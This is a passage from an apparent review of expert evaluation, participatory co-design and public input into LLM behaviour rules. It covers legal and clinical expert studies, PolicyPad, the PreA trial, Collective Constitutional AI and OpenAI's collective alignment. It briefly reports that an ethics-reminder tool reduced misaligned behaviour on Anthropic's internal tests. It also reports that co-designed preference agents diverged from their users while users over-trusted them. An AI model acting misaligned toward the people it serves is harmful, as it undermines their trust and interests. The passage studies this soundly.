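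The developers also treated a criterion as less important if most scores on it were perfect, because it didn't help them distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This rule makes sense for choosing between models, but a hospital that followed it would drop "never tells a patient to stop a prescribed drug" once both candidates passed, and wouldn't notice if a later version failed.

### Deciding what is acceptable

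A team can also ask experts what a chatbot should do. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts, most of them practising lawyers, when a chatbot should give legal advice to the public. The researchers prepared 33 realistic queries about matters such as housing, employment, family disputes and criminal procedure, some adapted from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In seven online workshops in August 2023, each expert picked two to four queries and chose among seven kinds of response, from refusing outright to recommending what the user should do. The experts then explained their choices to one another.

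The researchers drew 25 considerations from these discussions, including where the user lives, whether the user can realistically get a lawyer, and how much the query leaves out. The experts disagreed about individual cases but generally preferred that a chatbot provide information and help users work out what to ask, rather than tell them their legal position. One reason is that US states forbid unlicensed people to give legal advice. In California, for example, a paralegal may retrieve information for a client but may not give advice. An evaluator that scores only accuracy and completeness could mark an answer down for leaving out advice that lawyers think a chatbot shouldn't give.

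Lawyers have an interest in being the only people who give legal advice, and someone who posts on Reddit because she can't afford a lawyer might disagree with them about what is acceptable. The workshops recorded the profession's view, which a developer needs to know but doesn't have to treat as final.

In *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani, 2026), experts corrected the categories of a system that sorts phrases from a person's own account of their troubles into a list a therapist can scan. Clinicians rarely have time to label large datasets, so the lead researcher worked alone through a sample of 1,000 public posts, discarding 61 and labelling the rest under five headings: symptoms, risk, time, lifestyle and medical conditions. On new posts, the trained model's output closely matched the researcher's labels, with a word-overlap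 score of 0.91 out of 1.

Six mental health practitioners then marked up five posts each and compared their results with the model's. They mostly agreed with the model, and several accepted that it had found symptoms they had missed. But the model had put social withdrawal and money troubles under lifestyle, while the practitioners saw them as possible signs of depression. The overlap score couldn't have revealed this disagreement because the test labels used the same five headings as the training labels.

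The second version had ten categories, including separate ones for social withdrawal and financial instability. Eight other practitioners found them clear, and many estimated that the output matched their own reading by 80% to 95%. These are impressions based on 40 posts, and the lead researcher had again done the labelling.

Risk was the most sensitive category in both rounds. The researchers had defined severity by the number of symptoms, with five meaning mild depression and more than seven meaning severe. Practitioners considered suicidal thoughts critical regardless of the number. One said the second version would be "pretty trustworthy" without the risk category, but a therapist deciding whom to see first needs to know about risk more than anything else on the list.

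### Using less of an expert's time

Experts get tired of this work. One of Szymanski's consultants could manage only two or three simulated dialogues at a sitting because the problems kept repeating. The consultant started choosing unusual problems to stay interested, which skews the data towards them. Szymanski and colleagues suggest other formats, such as asking experts to think aloud while they work, which might also capture reasoning that a short typed answer leaves out.

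Developers can also reserve experts for decisions where one comment changes a lot. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the tedious part of building a tool to predict which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. The agent read emergency department notes, proposed yes-or-no questions about each child and chose the five that best predicted the diagnosis. An emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed the results after each of four rounds.

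The first version separated injured from uninjured children very well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But one of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn that from a scan, and the tool was supposed to help them decide whether to order the scan. Another question was whether the notes mentioned a standard coma scale, which reflected how staff wrote notes more than the child's condition. When the team removed patients whose diagnosis or scan results were already in the notes, the score fell to 0.88. By the fourth round, the tool had more sensible questions and scored 0.91.

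The team found these faults without labeling hundreds of notes by hand. The hospital's doctor could likewise read only the twenty drafts a month on which two LLM judges disagree most. She should also read a few chosen at random, because both judges may make the same mistake.

### The price of expertise

By late 2026, the best-paying platforms offered experts hundreds of dollars an hour for this work, though others offered far less. Cheong and colleagues had given their legal experts a $100 gift card for about an hour, and Alotaibi and colleagues paid practitioners £40 for a 90-minute workshop. Hospitals and universities will struggle to match the top commercial rates. Besides buying from vendors, some developers work more closely with experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a global network of physicians who review OpenAI's model outputs, identify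 failures and develop criteria.

Besides money, the teaching consultants had other reasons to help: they were curious about AI, trusted their colleagues and wanted a good tool for their own university. They told Szymanski they would have been less comfortable helping a for-profit company. Even so, one said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", and half-joked that it was trying to take the consultant's job.

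Most of the consultants doubted that a chatbot could do all of their work, which includes keeping the confidences of lecturers who fear for their careers. They may be right, but a university could employ fewer consultants even if a chatbot did only part of their work. Something similar had already happened to Katya, the marketer who lost work to ChatGPT.

Szymanski and colleagues propose consent forms that state whether a contribution will be used for training, testing or deployment, licences that restrict its use to research or to one organisation, and authorship or shared rights for contributors. Such terms would give experts more control than an hourly wage does. They wouldn't protect a consultant who refused to take part, since someone else could teach the chatbot the job.

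The hospital's doctor is harder to replace because her criteria go out of date. If the guidance on a blood-pressure drug changes, the judge will keep passing replies that follow the old advice until someone who knows about the change updates the criteria.

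## Co-design and participatory design

The hospital's managers had already decided that an LLM would draft the replies when the doctor wrote her test criteria and when the patient who asked for a label on AI-assisted messages came to his workshop. Organisations call such workshops co-design or participatory design, often without distinguishing the two.

Co-design means that designers and people not trained in design create something together. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the usual wording, which comes from Sanders and Stappers (2008). Co-design usually aims at a particular product and draws on what participants know. Participatory design is a tradition of co-design that began in Scandinavian workplaces and aims to share power with the people a technology affects. It adds a political commitment to democracy, and it may also address the workplace or institution around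 the product.

### Typographers and cardboard computers

In the 1970s, Scandinavian employers were computerising factories and offices, and trade unions feared that the new systems would replace skilled workers or leave them with duller jobs. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to projects in which researchers worked with those unions. In an early project, members of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union studied the computer systems their employers were planning and drew up their own demands. Norwegian unions later negotiated agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and a say in their introduction.

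UTOPIA, the newspaper project that Ehn described in his 1988 book, began in 1981 and moved from making demands about technology to designing it. Newspapers were switching to computers, and typographers risked losing the work of making up pages. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from Sweden and Denmark set out to develop tools that used typographers' skill. Much of the equipment was too expensive or didn't exist yet, so the project team built mock-ups from cardboard and paper, including an empty labelled box that represented a laser printer. Typographers used these props to act out laying out a page, and could show where a step got in their way without knowing anything about programming.

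UTOPIA was participatory design as well as co-design because the typographers' union helped decide what the project was for and could use its results in negotiations with employers. If a newspaper had simply invited the same typographers to a workshop on screen layouts, using the same cardboard, that would have been only co-design. Not everyone affected had a say, though. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that the early projects centred on workers and largely left out readers, writers and the wider public.

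### How much say participants get

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US government programmes for poor city districts, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. On the lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but nobody has to act on what they say. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give people real power over decisions.

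*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four modes of participation and combines them with four questions: why a project needs participation, what is open for discussion, who is involved, and what form their involvement takes. A project can do well on one question and badly on another, which a ladder of participation can't show because it measures only one thing. The paper doesn't claim that every project should aim for the last mode.

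| Mode | What participants do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Patients rate two draft replies |
| Include | Discuss options that others have set | Patients debate where a label should go |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Patients and nurses write rules for the drafts |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | A patients' group decides which problem to solve, and whether to use an LLM |

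Delgado and colleagues applied this framework to 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only 8 gave them any input into the model, such as which features it used, and only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Only 18 papers described meeting the same participants more than once, and no project let participants rule out AI.

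That last result partly reflects how the sample was selected, because if participants had persuaded the designers not to use AI, the project would probably not have produced a paper about an AI system. This selection effect doesn't explain the other figures, but they may not hold for LLMs, since the papers date from 2023 or earlier and include work on robots and predictive software.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed twelve of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to do more. Company targets, grant deadlines and legislation had often fixed the goal and the timetable before any participant joined. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing and that anyone who joined in every decision would have no time for the rest of their life. Both points are fair, but two hours of participation become worse than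 nothing if the organisation later cites them as proof that patients approved of the system.

A practical test follows from these findings:

- **Can participants change the goal?** Patients might prefer a quicker phone line to quicker written replies.
- **Can they refuse the system?** They might do so for everybody, or at least for themselves.
- **Can they see what became of their input?** This takes a record of what the project adopted, what it rejected and why.

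Delgado and colleagues found that participants rarely had the first two powers. The third question concerns the middle of Arnstein's ladder, where people speak without learning whether anyone acted. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes how a well-meant project can easily leave participants in that position. Members of the public at two workshops built 14 models of future AI agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. At a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry and elsewhere judged whether the ideas were feasible. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who had made the models missed the discussion of them. Schneiders and colleagues recommend keeping the same participants throughout.

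A workshop that fails all three parts of the test can still make a product easier to use, but calling the workshop "consultation" would be more accurate. The test doesn't cover who gets invited, which needs checking separately.

### Drafting rules and trying them out

Co-design of an LLM system often centres on a behaviour policy, a written statement of how the model should behave. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers held 19 online workshops in which nine mental health experts worked on rules for answering users' questions. Feng and colleagues, who took part as observers and facilitators, noticed that the experts had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see what the rules did. One expert worried that a good-sounding rule might have "an unanticipated consequence". The group also spent a lot of time on wording.

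Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared document editor connected to a model, and revised it with the same experts over three sessions. A group using it works in four steps:

1. The members read scenarios, which are short, realistic conversations between a user and a chatbot.
2. They agree on standards for the policy, for example that it should be clear and draw on professional practice.
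3. They draft rules together.
4. They have the model answer the scenarios again under the new rules, look for problems and revise.

In the last step, each member can also continue a conversation privately to see where the model goes wrong. If the group corrects a reply by hand, a second model suggests a rule that would have produced the corrected reply. At the hospital, nurses and patients might write "always ask what other medicines the patient takes", then find that the system also asks this when someone wants to know where to park.

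Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts in mental health and law, in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 with a simpler editor that had a chatbot beside it. The groups wrote 40 rules in PolicyPad (52% of the total there) that were new compared with published policies such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and 10 (18%) in the simpler editor. Many of the new rules covered when a chatbot should hand over to a person. One group of lawyers wanted a handover whenever a user needed to share confidential information.

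The new rules weren't necessarily better, since experts rating another group's policies gave new rules and the others the same typical score, 4 out of 5, for both importance and how far they agreed with them. Two members of the research team made the final decisions about which rules were new, after agreeing only moderately at first. The groups also accepted every rule the second model suggested, even though one expert said that the suggestions "weren't necessarily dead on", so some of the novelty may have come from the model.

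PolicyPad partly meets the third part of the test. Experts see at once how a rule changes a test model's replies, but they depend on a company to tell them whether it adopted the rule.

### An encyclopedia's editors

Professionals can't always state their standards until they see someone break them. Enni and colleagues found this with a prototype chatbot that answers questions from the articles of a Nordic online encyclopedia. At the first workshop, senior editors had a clear sense of the right tone but couldn't turn it into instructions.

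For the second workshop, in spring 2026, four editors each picked three real answers from a set of 20 and edited them as they would an article. They explained their changes, and the group turned the reasons into a list of values and rules, then worked through the contradictions. Next, the researchers showed them four answers written to provoke, including one full of emojis and one in the voice of a friend to middle-school pupils. The editors had to justify every correction by pointing to the list or add to it. Finally, they ranked the rules by value and by the effort needed to put them into practice.

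This produced five values and twelve rules. Several go against the way chatbots normally write, because the editors wanted answers that never address readers directly, make no assumptions about them and avoid figurative language. The provocative answers helped the editors state style rules that they had not managed to put into words earlier. Developers then reformatted the chatbot's answers to open with an impersonal summary and put the detail below.

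The editors could see what became of their input, but they didn't control the project's goal. Management owns the project, cares at least as much about reaching young readers as about tone, and can override the editors' rules without asking them. Enni and colleagues concede that the editors influenced the design but had no power over it. They propose making the editors co-owners and requiring a formal editorial process before anyone can override the rules. Readers took no part in the workshops.

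### Why LLMs are harder to design with

A typographer who moved a paper menu across a cardboard screen could be fairly sure what the finished menu would do, because ordinary software follows explicit rules. Designers of such software can write down a decision and check that the program carries it out. An LLM's behaviour comes from patterns it learned from text. Enni and colleagues explain that designers can steer it with prompts, filters and further training, but have to test what happens. A workshop can agree that the LLM should never tell a patient to stop a prescribed drug, but nobody can promise that every later reply will follow that rule. The same message can get different replies on different days, and the provider may replace the model after the workshop ends.

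The developer has also already shaped how the model behaves, which limits what a community can control. Elmqvist and colleagues cite research on this limit, called the "participatory ceiling". Designers tend to offer participants a say in the things that are easier to change. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* describes four sessions with five recovery coaches on the design of a chatbot for people recovering from addiction. The coaches tried a prototype and commented on matters such as its persona, the length of its replies and the sources it should rely on. A designer can adjust all of these with a prompt or a folder of documents.

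Participants need some idea of what an LLM can do before they can judge a proposal. Schneiders and colleagues opened their public workshops with an introduction to AI, but they worried that their own views would influence the opinions participants gave.

### What the PreA trial shows

Sharing power may be right whether or not it improves the product, but many developers adopt co-design because they expect a better system, and that expectation needs evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial that bears on it. The chatbot, PreA, asks patients about their symptoms and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. During its development, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 doctors from 11 Chinese provinces tried to make it fail and suggested changes.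 Their feedback led the team to aim for eight to ten exchanges per conversation, because doctors and patients had little time.

Between February and April 2025, the team randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

| Outcome | PreA alone | PreA with help | No PreA |
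|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 3.17 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.99 | No significant difference from PreA alone | 3.44 |
| Value of the report, rated by specialists (out of 5) | 3.69 | No significant difference from PreA alone | 1.73 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA alone than without it. This is the most reliable result because it comes from records rather than opinions. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report before the consultation, compared with 4 seconds for the control report, so their net saving was roughly 65 seconds per patient. Patients first spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so part of the work had moved from the specialist to the patient and the software.

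The ratings are weaker evidence. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists were bound to find PreA's report more useful because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex.

These results do not isolate the effect of co-design, because no group used a chatbot that engineers had built on their own. The trial only compares having PreA with not having it. Tao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that co-design works better than passively collecting local data. They rely on an earlier experiment comparing PreA with a copy they had trained further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. Experts assessed both on 300 simulated patients and scored PreA's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the copy's at 2.47.

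Both versions started from the same co-designed chatbot. The extra training used recordings of hurried consultations, and it overrode the co-designed instructions wherever the two conflicted. The experiment shows that developers can undo a careful design by training on poor examples. To measure what co-design adds, the team would have needed another version, written by engineers alone with the same model and medical guidelines.

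A sister trial also leaves the effect of co-design untested. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave all 2,113 participants a co-designed chatbot and randomly chose which of them also received short lessons on using it. People who had the lessons showed more awareness of their health needs (2.95 against 2.34), which is evidence that the lessons helped.

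These projects offer better evidence of what co-design can uncover. In Li and colleagues' pilot studies, 12 of 20 patients preferred to speak rather than type, and poor connections prevented 6 of 10 consultations in mountainous areas from finishing. The team added speech recognition and offline functions. An ordinary pilot might have revealed the same problems, but only if it had included mountainous areas.

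### Taking part and trusting too much

People who help to build a system may become worse judges of it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK, each of whom helped to create a "preference agent", a model instructed to answer questions about household energy as that person would. The agents didn't control anything in the home. Participants completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the results into a description. In an hour-long interview, they corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. Where the two differed a lot, they refined the description and tried again.

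Afterwards, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. In the same survey they answered questions about five new scenarios, which Fell also put to the agents. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, while at least one almost never did. People sometimes chose neither side, which the agents never did, and the agents' answers were more often strongly for or against. One scenario proposed slowing down car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent's answer was the one in favour. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents' answers focused on the benefits to the electricity grid.

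Fell suggests several causes for this misplaced trust. Participants had watched their agent improve until it mostly agreed with them, and they never saw how it performed on the new scenarios. People tend to value things they helped to make, and to accept general, flattering statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. A few participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. Each participant saw only one agent, so nobody could notice that the agents resembled one another more than the people did.

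With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that taking part made people trust their agents. They might have trusted a ready-made agent just as much. A mismatch also doesn't always mean the agent was wrong, since opinions on an unfamiliar subject can change within days. Researchers could better test whether taking part builds trust by giving half the participants an agent based on the survey alone, then comparing each group's trust with how well its agents performed.

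Until someone does this, a sensible precaution is to let people who did not help design the system judge it. Tao and colleagues took this precaution, and nobody who had helped design PreA took part in the trial.

### Unpaid work, decoration and bargaining power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues argued in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that much of what is called participation is either work or consultation for show. Some people improve AI systems by labelling images or correcting outputs, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. Others are consulted, which changes little but makes the product look democratic. The researchers call this "participation washing". They contrast both with participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share in decisions. Delgado and colleagues' review of 80 projects largely supports the criticism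 of consultation.

Elmqvist and colleagues accept the criticism and reply that Scandinavian participatory design has the methods most AI projects lack. They say the failures occur partly because participants usually join after developers have made the main technical decisions. Under their proposal, designers and users would learn from each other, keep alternatives open and consider how an AI system fits among the tools people already use. Projects would aim to strengthen whole groups as well as individual users, and would share decisions democratically.

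In one example, school pupils label the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and use the labels to train a language model. Their work is similar to that of the annotator who compared replies for the hospital's model, but the pupils also argue about what the labels should mean, find out how the labels affect a model, and use the result in class.

This answers the complaint about unpaid work better than the one about power. Elmqvist and colleagues chose projects they knew to illustrate their principles, so the examples don't test whether the principles work elsewhere. The typographers had a union that could bargain with employers, and no workshop method can replace one. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they write from a country with strong unions and high trust in institutions, and that design work has to connect with politics outside the workshop. Two of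 them, Enni and Bilstrup, also worked on the encyclopedia project. Even there, with committed researchers and a sympathetic institution, management still made the final decisions.

### The patient at the hospital's workshop

Managers had decided on faster written replies before the patient joined the workshop. If he had said that people mostly wanted someone to answer the phone, the facilitator could have written it down and moved on. He couldn't refuse the system for other patients, and could refuse it for himself only if the hospital offered replies without AI drafts. He would have to check his next message to see whether the hospital had adopted the label he suggested. Even if it had, the workshop would count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the hospital was free to ignore him.

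Patients in Montreal helped design MARVIN, a chatbot for people living with HIV. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients named taking medication regularly as their main difficulty, which helped determine what the chatbot would do. Patients also sat on a design committee with clinicians and researchers and voted on changes to the user experience. The team recommends paying patients fairly and keeping a log of decisions. MARVIN began with scripted answers, and its developers are only now adding LLMs. The account comes from the project's own team, which admits that too few women joined the early tests, perhaps partly because the chatbot ran on Facebook Messenger.

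The hospital could copy much of this cheaply. It could hold the first workshop before choosing any software and ask what is wrong with the way patients get answers now. It could let any patient opt out of drafted replies, and publish each suggestion with the decision and the reason for it. Giving the volunteers a veto over the whole system is harder to justify, because a dozen people have no mandate from the thousands of patients who did not attend, some of whom badly want quicker replies. A reasonable compromise would be a standing panel of patients who could pause the system while the hospital looks into a problem. The hospital should also have patients who attended no workshops judge the replies, in case those who did attend have become too favourable to the system.

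None of these measures would give him a say in how the model behaves before the hospital adds its own prompts, because the provider decides that for all its customers at once.

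## Public input into the rules for general-purpose models

A provider sells the same general-purpose model to all its customers, so its decisions about the model's rules affect all of them. The model that drafts the hospital's replies may also debug software and help children with their homework. The hospital can use a prompt to make the drafts more cautious about dizziness, but the provider has already decided what the model refuses to discuss and which rules a customer can override. A few companies own most of the leading models, and the hospital cannot change those models by holding a workshop.

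Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked members of the public what the rules should be.

### Foundation, subfloor and surface

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) doubt that such consultation can achieve much, and they call this limit the "participatory ceiling". They argue that participation depends on knowing what a system is for and whom it might harm. Patients can discuss a reply about dizziness in detail, but they have much less to go on when the uses are unlimited. The companies that build these models also don't answer to any particular community.

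Their alternative divides participation among three layers, named after the parts of a floor.

| Layer | What it contains | Who could take part | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | The wider public, with little influence | The provider's rules on medical advice |
| Subfloor | Tools, norms and governance for one field | Patients, clinicians and institutions in that field | Tests for drafted replies that many hospitals share |
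| Surface | One application | The people whom it affects | The hospital's own prompts, labels and opt-outs |

The subfloor is the new idea. It would let a joint group of patients and clinicians work out once that a reply about a blood-pressure drug needs a warning about fainting, and give the resulting test to every hospital. Otherwise, each hospital's patients would have to work this out for themselves. The group might also have some bargaining power, since a model provider has more reason to listen to two hundred hospitals than to one. But somebody would have to pay for the group's work, and a model adapted to medicine still inherits the biases of the general model it is built on.

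In *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, Fischer (2026) contrasts LLMs with the software he and his colleagues built for decades, which users could inspect and change. A few companies train LLMs centrally, and the people who depend on them can neither see how they work nor modify them. He proposes a principle of "substrate accountability", under which a system built on an LLM must provide transparency about the model, notice of which version is running, a choice of models and oversight by the community. The hospital could ask for notice of the version and a choice of models in its next contract.

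Fischer overstates the point a little, since anyone with the skill and equipment can retrain a model whose developer has published its weights. But few patients' groups could do so. Fischer doesn't expect companies to hand over control of their models, because of the cost, complexity and safety risks. Customers can add their own documents or fine-tune a model, but only as far as the owner allows.

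### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tried to give the public a say in the rules for a general-purpose model. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, but had the public write the principles, which Anthropic normally wrote itself.

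A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced repetition and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

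Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An agent with access to email can report such activity, so the same statement would probably be worth putting to a vote today.

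Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Here are two invented statements, supposing that group A contains 80% of the voters:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit when it isn't sure | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
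| The AI should always suggest seeing a doctor | 99% | 70% | 93% | 0.69 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement would fail even though more people support it. The formula keeps a large group from outvoting a small one, but the score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four, so it would pass only with two groups.

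The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they expected training to work best with a document of similar length. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Researchers trained one model on a constitution based on public input and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

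The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. The two models did equally well at maths and language, and raters found them about equally helpful. For harmlessness, raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer.

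On questions from opinion polls, the public model's answers were less like those of Americans, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. So comparing a model's opinions with a population's, as the studies of WEIRD values did, doesn't show what that population wants from a model.

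Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. No one voted on what should happen when principles conflict, so the model has to settle such conflicts by itself. For example, the public constitution favours "clear and concise answers", which might lead the model to leave the fainting warning out of a reply to the dizzy patient. But it also contains a principle, borrowed from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, against letting people come to harm through inaction, which is a reason to keep the warning.

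### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of general principles. It had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people by the time it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the February update of its behaviour policy. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a larger exercise.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, three generated to reflect different opinions and one from GPT-4o. They also gave reasons and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

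To test whether the Spec matched their views, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking read it and rank the same answers by how well they followed it. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

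GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the answers, had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI accepts that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, the model's rankings could have matched participants' simply because of that training, so 80% agreement doesn't mean 80% support for the Spec. OpenAI could check by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Spec would explain little of it.

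OpenAI looked for changes to its rules in two ways. In the automated method, a model analyzed the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want models to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher could not read the responses of a much larger crowd this way.

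OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It was less willing to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, which users and developers can't override. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidance on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica for adults among the proposals it did not adopt.

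OpenAI had reasons for caution. Someone who ranks one persuasive message doesn't have to think about a campaign that sends a million individually tailored ones. Participants who judged erotica on its own weren't weighing it against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT after all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to critics by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The decision was in line with the participants' leanings, but there is no evidence that they caused it, and OpenAI chose when to make it.

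### What happened to the policies in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a process in which the public can suggest changes to the policy but only employees decide on them. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that many changes since the first version, in 2024, came from public input, including feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs".

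On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Neither Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) nor Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) mentions a public survey or vote behind the new structure. Constantin does report that, after publishing the document, OpenAI invited the public to say where they disagree with its balance.

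Public input from 2025 may well still be in the text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. But there is no good evidence that the public influenced the choice of the five values or their order.

Anthropic has moved from surveying a cross-section of the public to consulting selected experts and traditions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers in its acknowledgements without naming them. Enterprise AI World reports that Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude.

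In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* announced dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company planned to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. It hoped the conversations "might inform" its constitution, but this wording does not commit the company to acting on them.

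The dialogues have had at least one practical result. Scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The scholars' contribution here was an idea for training, not a decision about what values the model should have.

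The consultation has critics. In Scientific American, the philosopher Carissa Véliz warns that religious feelings "give leaders more leverage to inspire obedience in followers". Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. This would at least give outsiders a text that Anthropic didn't write and can't revise, but human rights law offers little guidance on how firmly a model should urge a dizzy patient to phone.

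### How to combine what people want

Every procedure that asks many people has to combine their answers into one set of rules. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares ways of doing so. One of these is the Borda count, a voting rule that ordinary preference training implicitly uses. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want to apply the theory to all of AI development, of which a constitution covers only part. The public could have a say on whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, and then on its data, labels, architecture and training objectives.

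Different decisions need different kinds of vote, and Bachmann and colleagues point to three existing branches of voting theory. Multi-winner voting selects a set of options, such as the principles in a constitution. Portioning divides a fixed amount, such as the share of training data for each language. Epistemic voting treats votes as imperfect evidence of a fact, so it would suit disagreements between annotators about medical facts but not about tone.

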